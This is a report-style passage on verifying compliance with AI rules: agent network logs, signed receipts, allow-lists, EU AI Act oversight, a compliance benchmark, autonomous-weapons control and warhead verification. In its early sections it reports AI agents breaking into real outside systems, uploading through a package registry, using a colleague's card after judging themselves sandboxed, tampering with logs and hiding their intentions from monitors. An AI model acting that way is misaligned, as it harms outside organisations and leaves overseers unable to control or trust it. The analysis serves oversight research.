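Anthropic's filters for its commercial models would have blocked the first three incidents near the start, because the instructions described an attack exercise. They would also have blocked the exercise if the model had stayed on the practice machines. The filters can therefore prevent this kind of intrusion, but a flag from them isn't evidence of one.

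The transcripts contained much of the evidence needed to tell whether the target was real, including genuine security certificates and the names of real companies. The failure was largely that the models and the monitor misread this evidence, and a better evaluator could make fewer such errors.

An automated check of the network logs could have largely settled whether the agents had reached systems outside the test. A device at the edge of the test environment would have recorded connections to public addresses, and a short program could have compared those addresses with a list of the practice machines. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

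But some Internet connections are authorised. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case where the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 Internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions online. A log of that test would show forbidden connections among permitted ones, and it might not be possible to tell them apart by address alone.

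Consent is much harder to establish. The transcripts hinted that there was none, since the prompts named fictional targets and nobody in them gave permission to attack a real company. But the organisers could have arranged permission by telephone, which the transcripts would not show. When asked what the website was, Opus 4.7 gave an average probability of 47 per cent that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and nothing in the transcript could rule that out.

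The owner could have settled the question by confirming whether any such arrangement existed, but only if someone asked. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions, so a Verifier that waited for complaints would have heard nothing from them. Under a treaty, asking would also mean telling an outsider, possibly in a third country, that the Prover's agent might have been inside their systems, and few states would agree to that in advance.

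### Recorded replies and signed receipts

Saving every reply the agent receives is the easiest partial remedy. It lets the Verifier replay the agent's half of the session, and if the gateway commits to the replies as they arrive, the Prover can't rewrite them later. However, the Prover can still arrange for the agent to receive a false reply.

A signed receipt from the outside service makes that harder. The service signs the request, its reply and the time with a private key, and anyone can check the signature against the service's published key. Ordinary encrypted web traffic is no substitute, because both ends share the session keys and the Prover could make up a reply afterwards. If PyPI issued these, a receipt would have proved that the package had reached the real registry, since a simulated registry wouldn't have PyPI's key. The check is arithmetic, so persuasive reasoning in the transcript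 couldn't have changed the result.

A receipt proves that whoever holds the key sent the reply, but not that the reply is true. The Prover may also control the service, or hand over only the receipts that suit it. The Verifier can catch missing receipts by comparing them with the gateway's record of outgoing requests, but only if the services on the list sign everything. Receipts will rarely record a break-in, because few victims will have set up their systems to issue them.

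Even an accurate payment record doesn't prove that an agent bought what the user wanted. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a cheap hotel room on Friday, and the agent books a non-refundable one for £140. The bank's signed record proves only that someone used this card to place this order at this price. The saved instruction helps, but only the user can decide what counts as cheap. If the user had signed a spending limit of £100 beforehand, software could show that the agent had broken it, but the same check would pass a £90 room on the wrong side of town.

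The payment record also does not prove that the agent was entitled to use the card. Anthropic found a training exercise in which Mythos 5 recognized that it was in a sandbox and used this to justify buying a ticket with a colleague's card. In a real shop, the payment record would look the same whether or not the colleague had agreed.

### Attested environments and allow-lists

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that extends confidential computing to whole agents. The agents run at the lowest of three privilege levels. A supervising program above them intercepts each tool call and checks it against a written policy before letting it through. Omega then records the action in a log designed to reveal tampering, and links the action to the agent's identity, its input and the policy. Omega's attestation covers the agent's code, the model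 and the tools.

Keeping the log out of the agent's reach is sensible. Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents in the OpenAI incident tried to tamper with logs while tricking the software that scored their work.

Omega can prove which agent ran, under which policy, and what passed between it and its tools. But Bodea and colleagues treat external services as untrusted. In the Claude incidents, a log of these exchanges would have accurately recorded the false statement that there was no Internet access. Their design also doesn't defend against physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a customer worried about a cloud company's compromised software, but under a treaty the Prover might own the building and have physical access to the hardware.

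A simpler policy is an allow-list, which names the services an agent may reach and blocks all others. It would probably have prevented the four incidents, since Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The block has to be outside the model, because written instructions are much weaker. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90 per cent of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read. When three more turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent.

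With an enforced list, the Verifier can check mechanically that every request went to an approved destination, but not that the agent behaved well there. Many lists would include package registries because programming agents use them routinely, and Mythos 5 did its damage through one. A finer policy could allow downloads from a registry and forbid uploads. Email is harder to restrict this way because harmful and harmless messages go through the same service.

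The strictest version keeps every tool inside the perimeter. A programming agent can often work with a local copy of the package registry, so the Verifier can recompute the tool's replies as well as the model's actions. This restriction would not work for an agent that books hotel rooms, because it has to communicate with the hotel's systems outside the perimeter.

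## Human oversight and risk management under the EU AI Act

Many AI laws regulate people and organisations as well as computers. They specify who must oversee a system, what that person must understand, and how a company must manage risk. A perimeter around a data centre does little to verify compliance with these requirements, because much of the relevant activity happens in offices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight, and Article 9 covers risk management. Both apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, score people's credit or act as safety components in regulated products. Under the Act, the company that develops such a system is the "provider" and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer".

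*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to do five things, from understanding the system's limits to stopping it. *Article 9*, also published by the Commission, sets out a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them, and takes "appropriate and targeted" measures until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable".

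Neither article applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses that includes hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to explain the rules were late. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and have only given the EU more time.

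Human regulators and assessors will enforce the EU AI Act's articles on human oversight and risk management, and they can ask questions. If two states copied these articles into a treaty and left verification to software, the software could check only some of the requirements.

### The overseer's five abilities

| What the overseer must be able to do | What software can check | What it can't observe |
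|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | The provider supplied instructions | Whether the overseer understood them |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much | The screen displayed a warning | Whether the warning had any effect |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation came with each output | What the overseer took it to mean |
| Disregard or reverse the output | The override command works | Whether the overseer feels free to use it |
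| Stop the system | The stop command halts it | Whether the button on the desk sends that command |

The stop function is the easiest oversight measure to verify. Software can run a copy of the system, send the stop command at random moments, and check that the system halts within a set time, such as two seconds. Article 14 also requires the system to halt "in a safe state". The parties would have to define that state for each use, because a hiring tool can just stop, but a program that controls traffic lights can't leave every light green.

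Testing the override command is just as simple, but the overseer also needs the authority to use it. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority". According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to assume that pointing to an organisational chart is enough. A chart shows who may overrule the system, but not how the company has treated people who did.

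The system's log also can't show whether human oversight is effective. If an overseer has approved 10,000 recommendations in a row, the log doesn't show whether the system was right every time, the overseer stopped reading the recommendations, or a manager complained that overrides slow everything down.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, for instance in policing and border control, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Software can count two digital signatures but can't confirm that both people looked at the match, or that one person didn't hold both keys. Rules requiring a human to approve a military strike have the same weakness.

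The interpretation of the duty on over-reliance determines how much of it software can check. Article 14 requires the provider to *enable* overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to display a notice. If so, software could verify compliance completely, but the check would show nothing about how people use the system. They argue that the law should demand measures that make over-reliance less likely. That would be a better rule, but the Verifier would need evidence about people's behaviour.

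Much of that evidence would have to come from the deployer. The screen design and instructions, which the provider controls, can affect automation bias, but so can workload, training and working conditions, which the deployer controls. Tiredness can also affect it, but may not be recorded.

### Testing the overseer

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that someone has told the overseer about over-reliance, that the overseer has had adequate training, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a company could tick every box and still have oversight that doesn't work. Alternatively, researchers could run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period, and measure whether the overseers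 notice its errors and step in.

An experiment like this can create some of the missing record. Suppose the tester hides 50 errors among 1,000 decisions and the other 950 are correct. The overseer reverses 40 of the errors and 19 of the correct decisions, which gives a recall of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. Software can calculate both from the log. The false alarms matter because, as Laux and Ruschemeier warn, the Act's focus on over-reliance might encourage providers to design systems that make overseers reject too much.

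Testing human oversight with planted errors only works when the correct answer is known. A tester can plant a job application with the wrong exam result, but can't create one from an applicant who objectively deserved the job. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that for many decisions it will be difficult or impossible to identify the unbiased outcome, and so to prove that automation bias occurred. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once.

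These experiments are also expensive, and their results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is unclear how often a company should repeat them as its software and staff change. Under a treaty, the Prover could also cheat by sending its best people, telling them which decisions were false, or having a program press the buttons. The Verifier would probably need an inspector in the room to rule this out.

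### "Appropriate" and "acceptable"

Risk management leaves better digital records than human oversight does. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider can lock these in with a cryptographic commitment before the test. Software can also check that the tests took place before release, that reviews happened on schedule, and that the risk management file lists a measure for every risk.

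But the thresholds must also be "appropriate" to the system's purpose, and the remaining risk "acceptable". The Act sets a number for its compute threshold but not for these terms. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 3 per cent of qualified applicants under 50 and 5 per cent of those over 50. Even if the record is complete and everyone accepts the figures, they do not determine whether a gap of two percentage points is acceptable.

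Article 9 requires the residual risk of a high-risk AI system to be judged acceptable, but it doesn't say who makes that judgement. If the provider's own judgement is enough, a signed statement would prove compliance, but if a regulator's judgement is required, software can't verify compliance until the regulator has decided.

The meaning here is unsettled, and careless drafting is not the only reason. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of law. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but may or may not cover a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that lawmakers can't remove such borderline cases in advance, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they would want in cases they never imagined. Guidelines on interpretation reduce the doubt but don't eliminate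 it, since they also use general words.

A recent example is the Digital Omnibus, which bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. For systems not intended for this purpose, the ban depends partly on whether the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under an explanatory recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, but someone still has to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

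One reply is that regulators can settle the meaning as they go. Hart himself described legislatures that set a general standard and leave a specialised body to write the detailed rules. The EU does this through harmonised standards, technical specifications from European standards bodies. Under the Act, a system that conforms to them is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. If a standard allowed a gap of at most one percentage point between groups, a program could easily detect that the hiring tool was in breach.

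The drawback of a fixed rule, as Hart saw, is that it settles cases nobody has thought about yet. Suppose the standard limits the gap between men and women and the gap between younger and older applicants. A tool wrongly rejects 2 per cent of younger women and older men, but 10 per cent of younger men and older women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 6 per cent for men, for women, for the young and for the old, so the program finds no gap. The drafters could add combined groups to the standard, but other omissions would remain.

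Standards can also become outdated. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias. This seems sensible for a regulator, but it would be awkward for two hostile states that must approve the checking code in advance, because any new study could reopen the negotiations.

All but one of the standards were still in development in October 2026, when the one on quality management appeared. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, since a company can always claim afterwards that it chose the best possible arrangement.

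Lawmakers can also make a rule easier to check by demanding less. The Act used to require companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the Digital Omnibus, they only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The change was meant to reduce the burden on companies, but it also helps a Verifier. Training records are decent evidence that a company has met the new duty, whereas compliance with the old one depended on what staff had learned.

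### How well language models judge compliance documents

An AI evaluator might be able to apply a vague rule in cases where most lawyers would agree. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the EU AI Act.

Because hardly any real compliance files are public, GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, was used to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. The model first invented systems for eight uses, including traffic safety, exam monitoring and hiring. It then came up with subtle ways each system might violate one of five articles, including Articles 9 and 14. Finally, it wrote the excerpts, a third of them meant to show compliance and the rest violations.

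Six people with legal training, ranging from a law student to qualified attorneys, labelled the excerpts. Three of them read each excerpt and scored its probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The instructions allowed about 20 minutes per excerpt.

One excerpt describes SafeRoute, a system that predicts road hazards. Outlying districts had about 35 per cent of the road network but supplied less than 12 per cent of the incident reports in its training data, and the system underestimated the risks there. The company had tried to correct this, with limited success, and warned users. The annotators gave SafeRoute 2, 3 and 3 for compliance with Article 10, on data quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 3, for much the same reasons.

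The researchers compared ten models with the median human score for each excerpt. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Same score as the median | Higher (more lenient) | Lower (stricter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. A separate statistical test measured whether a model could replace a human annotator, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three annotators in the comparison. AI has improved a great deal since these models came out, so current models would probably do better.

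The direction of the errors matters because a lenient evaluator lets violations through. Instructing GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its average leniency from 0.46 points to 0.13 but raised its average error from 0.56 to 0.64.

The annotators also disagreed with one another. Their agreement score was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from one unusually strict annotator and one unusually lenient one. Without them, agreement rises to 0.79, so part of the problem was how people used the rating scale.

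Some of the annotators' disagreement, however, was about the law. One annotator explained that Article 10 has few bright-line requirements, so it was unclear how bad a system had to be to get the lowest score. The widest split was over a credit-scoring system's compliance with Article 9, which the three annotators scored 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 5 would have matched the median exactly, even though one annotator thought compliance very unlikely. A better model might predict the majority's view more often, but that wouldn't show which reading of the law was right.

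### Whether the document is true

High agreement on a document is not evidence that the document is true. AIReg-Bench deliberately did not test for lying, since its instructions for inventing violations excluded any that consisted of lies or missing details in the paperwork. SafeRoute's file reported the shortage of data from outlying districts, but a company that wanted to hide it could have deleted that sentence or changed 12 per cent to 35.

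The excerpts also show how easy it would be to fake a compliance file. They describe systems that don't exist, and GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to invent realistic evidence where it needed to. The annotators still gave them a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5. A dishonest Prover could generate hundreds of versions in the same way, score them with a similar evaluator, and submit the highest-scoring one. Marino and colleagues acknowledge that developers could manipulate their documentation to get the result they want.

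A commitment to the file would prove only that nobody had changed it since. But the Verifier can check some claims directly against the data or the model. If a Prover reports that 35 per cent of its training examples come from outlying districts, software can count them in the committed data. If it reports an error rate of 2 per cent, software can run the model on the Verifier's own examples.

A purely digital check can't reliably verify a claim that three engineers met every week to discuss risks. The Verifier could ask for calendars, minutes and messages, and an evaluator could look for contradictions among them. Lying would then take more work, but the Prover would have written all of those files, and language models have made consistent forgeries much easier to produce.

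Human assessors can also question people. Compliance experts told Marino and colleagues that real assessments often involve a long exchange between lawyers, technical staff and regulators. An engineer who never attended a meeting may struggle to answer an unexpected question about it. The benchmark included no such exchange, and a sealed system in which both sides approve every question in advance would leave little room for one.

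### Counting the requirements that software can handle

Researchers and governments have tried to quantify how much of a rulebook can be automated. In *Information Security Automation* (2011), Montesino and Fenz estimated that tools could automate about 30 per cent of the computer security controls in two widely used catalogues. FedRAMP 20x, a US programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, began in 2025 with the goal of automating checks for more than 80 per cent of its requirements.

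The first figure is an estimate of the number of existing controls that tools could operate. The second is a target for checking requirements that the programme was rewriting with automation in mind. The figures therefore don't show that automation almost tripled.

The share of requirements that software can verify also depends on how one counts them. Of the five abilities in Article 14, only stopping the system is close to fully testable by software, so the share is 20 per cent. If a standard divided the stop function into nine tests and left the other four abilities whole, software could verify 9 of 13 requirements, or 69 per cent, without providing any more evidence about the overseer. A high percentage therefore means little unless the remaining requirements are less important, and most of Article 14's purpose depends on them.

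COMPL-AI, a 2024 project by Guldimann and colleagues, turned requirements of the Act into benchmarks for language models. Because the benchmarks test only the model, false documents can't skew the results, but the benchmarks also can't measure what an overseer understands or how many cases the deployer gives that person per hour.

### The case for computational compliance

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, expect software to take over legal compliance altogether and propose starting with AI. Cost is one reason. They cite an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost. But they think manual compliance would fail even if it were free. AI systems can contain dozens of models and more training data than anyone could read, and they change so often that an auditor's findings may be out of date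 by the time the audit is finished.

Their design uses two programs, the Inspector and the Mechanic. The Inspector examines the AI system and identifies any violation. The Mechanic fixes the violation, and the Inspector checks again. For example, if the Inspector finds too many errors in a training set, it reports which data are at fault and which provision they violate. The Mechanic then corrects the data and retrains the model. If the two programs get stuck in a loop, the controlling software might pause the AI system.

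The argument about speed is persuasive for rules on data and models. If a system changes every week, an annual audit examines one version in 52, while an automatic test of its error rate or stop function could cover them all. Even a partial check may be worth having if it runs all the time.

Marino and Lane's design has difficulty meeting its own conditions when rules concern people. They require the Inspector's input, which includes human oversight mechanisms, to cover everything relevant to compliance, to be current, and to be attestable where it comes from untrusted sources. They describe remote attestation of such information as an open problem even for technical components such as datasets, and a chip's attestation of the code it runs doesn't show what an overseer understands.

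Marino and Lane also concede that real grey areas in compliance would jeopardise the value and viability of their approach. The scores of 1, 5 and 5 in Marino's benchmark suggest that such areas exist. The Inspector could refer these cases to a person, but then compliance would no longer be fully computational.

The Mechanic may edit documentation as well as code, data and models, which creates a further risk. If the Inspector relies heavily on documents, the easiest repair may be to reword them. The Inspector would then report compliance although nothing else had changed. Similarly, models in OpenAI's monitoring experiments learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking. Marino and Lane want future Inspectors to examine models and data as well as documents, which would reduce this risk for claims that software can test directly.

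They suggest that the developer could run the Mechanic while an auditor or regulator runs the Inspector. This provides an outside check but also lets the developer try one version after another until the Inspector accepts one. A Verifier could limit the number of attempts and ignore any document change without a matching change in the system. A company that sincerely wants to comply would have little reason to exploit repeated attempts and could find the design very useful. The design could even limit how many cases an overseer receives per shift, though it couldn't detect whether the overseer was reading them.

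## Human control of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. Many governments want a rule requiring people to keep control of such weapons. The rule resembles the human oversight required by Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but compliance is even harder to verify because the computer may be inside a drone or missile, far from any data centre, and weapon designs are among the secrets states guard most closely.

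### Where the talks stand

Governments have discussed such a rule for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few objections can block a new protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed one. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the states will then decide whether to make it binding.

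Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 governments that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the outcome. The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that the existing laws of war cover these weapons. It told a preparatory meeting in September that each state should choose its own forms of human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

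On 4 September the states' experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future instrument, including a requirement for control and human judgement. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless called the result a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

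An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and suggests how states should ensure it. A human should assess the legal obligations. Commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon shouldn't be able to make significant changes to its own mission, and there should be a way to deactivate it in time.

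Some requirements for human control are nearly digital rules already. If a commander allows a drone to attack at most three vehicles in the next two hours, inside a five-kilometre square, a program can compare those limits with a trustworthy record of the flight. But a human's legal assessment may leave no trace, and the term "context-appropriate" doesn't specify how much control is enough. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target.

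Adopting the elements didn't resolve this. On the day of adoption, Turkey put on record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on an international law blog, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Stop Killer Robots (2026) warned in August that focusing on legal compliance could downplay the broader importance of human control.

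The chair explained that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon that picks its own targets within a category, such as tanks, is covered even if people chose the category. The same drone could fall inside or outside the definition depending on its software, so a Verifier would have to establish what the software can do and make sure nobody changes it afterwards.

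### Looking inside the weapon

Harack and colleagues consider several ways to verify rules about AI in weapons. They rate such rules as verifiable to a very limited degree today and to a limited degree after five years of serious effort. They expect rules for data centres to be verifiable by then.

The Prover could try to show that the AI cannot fire the weapon. Suppose a drone steers itself, but its trigger responds only to a radio signal from a human operator. The Prover would give the design to an agent of the Verifier, perhaps from a neutral country. The agent would examine the drones to confirm that nothing connects the navigation computer to the trigger, and would have to repeat this check in some form for every drone of that type.

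The agent would also see the sensors, the radio and much else unrelated to the rule. Harack and colleagues point out that an enemy could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to work out countermeasures. Inspectors have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. Methods that reveal less might help here too, but they remain speculative for AI-enabled weapons.

The Prover could also undo the restriction without modifying the drone, by replacing the remote operator with a program that sends the firing signal. Inspecting the drone again would not detect this. The restriction would still have some value, because the drone would need a radio link to the program, which jamming can break. If the Prover rewired the drone instead, a whistleblower, a spy or captured wreckage might reveal the change.

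Another approach is to show that the weapon's computer is too weak for full autonomy. An inspector would examine the processor, the memory, the internal data connections and the power supply. But the inspection would reveal how much the weapon can compute and perhaps how long it can operate, and both facts would help a rival plan to defeat it.

A hardware limit of this kind spares the Verifier from reading any code, but it depends on an accurate estimate of how much computing autonomy needs. Suppose recognising vehicles in live video takes four trillion operations a second and the drone's chip can perform one trillion. If engineers later write a model that is four times as efficient, the Prover can run it on the inspected chip. A crude program that attacks anything emitting a certain radar signal would need much less computing, and might have run on the chip from the start.

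The parties could instead permit autonomy only with an approved model. The Verifier would test the model in a closed data centre, with all the difficulties of testing capabilities, and then confirm that the weapon contains the same model. However, the Prover can change the software after the Verifier has checked the device. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem.

In the least speculative proposed solution, technicians first load the approved model onto the weapon in a facility that both sides have inspected. The weapon encrypts the model with a key that exists only in its own hardware, and the Verifier records a hash of the encrypted model. An inspector can later check the weapon, or possibly its wreckage, against that hash without being able to read the model. If someone damages the device or cuts its power, the key is lost.

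Harack and colleagues don't know of anyone who has built this hardware, and they optimistically guess that building it would take several years of focused work. Without the encryption, an inspector with access to the weapon might be able to steal the model. Even with encryption, inspectors need to get close to the weapon, which reveals something about its construction.

Updates are a bigger practical problem, because even a harmless one changes the hash. If a state has 1,000 drones and updates each of them every two weeks, it has to carry out 26,000 supervised installations a year. A stricter version would permanently bind one model to each device. That would block forbidden updates, but it would also block the ones an army needs when its enemy changes tactics.

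Both sides would also have to trust the chip that holds the key, even though its designer might have hidden a weakness in it. One safeguard that Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest for AI chips, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, is to install two security processors, one from each of two rival blocs, and lock the device if their outputs differ. This might be tolerable in a data centre, but an army seems very unlikely to accept a missile that a rival's chip could lock.

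### What an approval log can prove

Because weapons are hard to inspect, the parties could instead check how they are used. The simplest way is for a chip in the weapon to enforce the rules. Harack and colleagues compare this to consumer satellite-navigation receivers, which have to shut down above certain speeds or altitudes to prevent their use in ballistic missiles. But checking the rules would take up some of the weapon's computing power and give the Prover possession of the test material. Armed forces also may not tolerate equipment that can switch itself off in battle.

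Keeping a log is less intrusive. An August draft of the experts' text called for weapons to be traceable and explainable, as an ICRC working paper notes. Under a 2013 proposal by Gubrud and Altmann, which Harack and colleagues discuss, the Prover would record each use of a weapon, send the Verifier cryptographic commitments to the records, and reveal the records later, possibly after the war. Sending the commitments in daily or weekly bundles would help hide how many weapons are in the field. None of this needs speculative technology, although a weapon that operates for months may not be able to store all the data. If the data are stored at a base instead, the Verifier has to consider whether they match what the weapon recorded.

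Suppose the log shows that an operator's account approved an attack 40 seconds after the target appeared on the screen. The entry would be identical whether the operator spent that time comparing the image with a map and looking for civilians or thinking about something else. It is therefore impossible to tell from the log whether anyone exercised judgement.

The log can sometimes show that judgement was missing. If a target's file contained six images and the operator approved the attack without opening any of them, the operator can't have weighed that evidence on that screen. An approval after one second is also hard to defend. The parties might therefore set a minimum time, say one minute, which software could verify exactly. But an operator could comply by waiting out the minute without considering the evidence.

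A fully autonomous weapon might attack without anyone approving each target. The human judgement comes earlier, when someone decides what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. The log would show the limits that person entered, but not whether they had thought about who might walk into the area an hour later.

### The strike on a school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much can depend on such records. Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its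 own findings by 26 November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision, but that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike, if any. If a person did approve each strike, Maven isn't an autonomous weapon under the definition in the Geneva talks, and a rule requiring human approval would permit it.

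The published total of a thousand targets in 24 hours doesn't show how carefully people reviewed each one. A single team reviewing them in sequence would have had about 86 seconds per target, which seems too short for careful review. But 20 teams working in parallel around the clock could each have spent almost half an hour on each of their targets, and staff may have reviewed many of the targets before the war.

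A complete digital log would show when the school's location entered the target list, whether a person or a program put it there, and how old the images and intelligence in the file were. It would also show whether the file contained a warning and whether anyone had opened it. It could identify the accounts that approved the strike and how long each had the file open. If the log included every request to a language model, it would show whether Claude had processed this target and what Claude had produced.

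The claim about over-reliance on AI would be harder to resolve. An officer might have accepted an outdated entry because the software recommended it, or might have accepted the same entry from a human analyst, and the log could look the same in both cases. It would also omit a warning given by telephone or a spoken order to hurry. Amodei's statement about the final decision could be true, and the log could confirm it, even if the person who decided had no real chance of noticing that the target was a school.

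Palantir's statement also raises the question of what it means for software to be at fault. Suppose Maven displayed exactly what was in the database, but users had to click twice to see the date of the intelligence. Engineers could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the software was at fault.

All these answers depend on letting someone outside the armed forces examine the log. Almost nine months after the war began, the United States had not published even its own conclusions, so it seems unlikely to show a rival the underlying records.

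### Settling for indirect evidence

Verifying an agreement may not require proof of what an operator was thinking. The laws of war already require commanders to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and states value those laws even though nobody can inspect that judgement. On this view, it is enough to check that operators work in conditions that make good judgement likely.

The rolling text contains most of what such an agreement would need. States would conduct legal reviews of new weapons and of later changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets. They would train operators, give them interfaces they can understand, guard against automation bias and investigate incidents. Harack and colleagues observe that the talks are already moving toward this kind of agreement, in which states mostly rely on their own systems to follow their own interpretation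 of the rules and other states see very little of the details.

The design of an operator's interface can provide indirect evidence of human control. An operator who sees the age of every image and has ten minutes to decide could make a considered decision, but has little real control if the system attacks after five seconds unless someone objects. The parties could also use the experiments that researchers have proposed for overseers under the EU AI Act. In an exercise, organisers could include a school that the database wrongly lists as a barracks and count how many crews notice.

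This approach is weak because the Prover supplies nearly all the evidence. The rolling text makes the exchange of practices on legal reviews voluntary and allows for national security concerns. Turkey insisted that nothing in the experts' final report should require states to share source code or training data. As with software updates, a state could also show visitors the ten-minute interface, then switch to the five-second one when a war starts.

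How much this matters depends on what the states fear. A state that mainly fears killing civilians by mistake has its own reasons to train its crews and design better screens, and an agreement could help it learn from others. Harack and colleagues suggest that even opening records years later might deter some misuse and strengthen new legal norms. But a state may instead fear that its rival will stop requiring human approval so it can attack faster, or keep its drones fighting when their radio links are jammed. Training certificates and weapons reviews offer little protection against that, because the rival could make the change overnight without changing its paperwork.

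## Confirming a nuclear warhead by measurement

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict between proof and secrecy for decades. A state that promises to dismantle warheads has to show that the objects it takes apart are warheads, without revealing how they are built. The main technical answer has been a machine that measures the object, keeps the readings secret and reports only yes or no. This machine is the closest precedent for a sealed computer that reports whether an AI developer has kept a rule.

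Past treaties mostly avoided the need to confirm warheads by measurement. Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that the United States and Russia count missiles, submarines and bombers and attribute an agreed number of warheads to each. A treaty that also limited warheads in storage would require inspectors to check them one by one.

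### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a way for the agency to confirm that plutonium taken out of weapons programmes stayed out. The two states would have been the Provers and the IAEA the Verifier. The agency's usual instruments would have revealed secrets about the weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, so the two states couldn't simply agree to share the readings.

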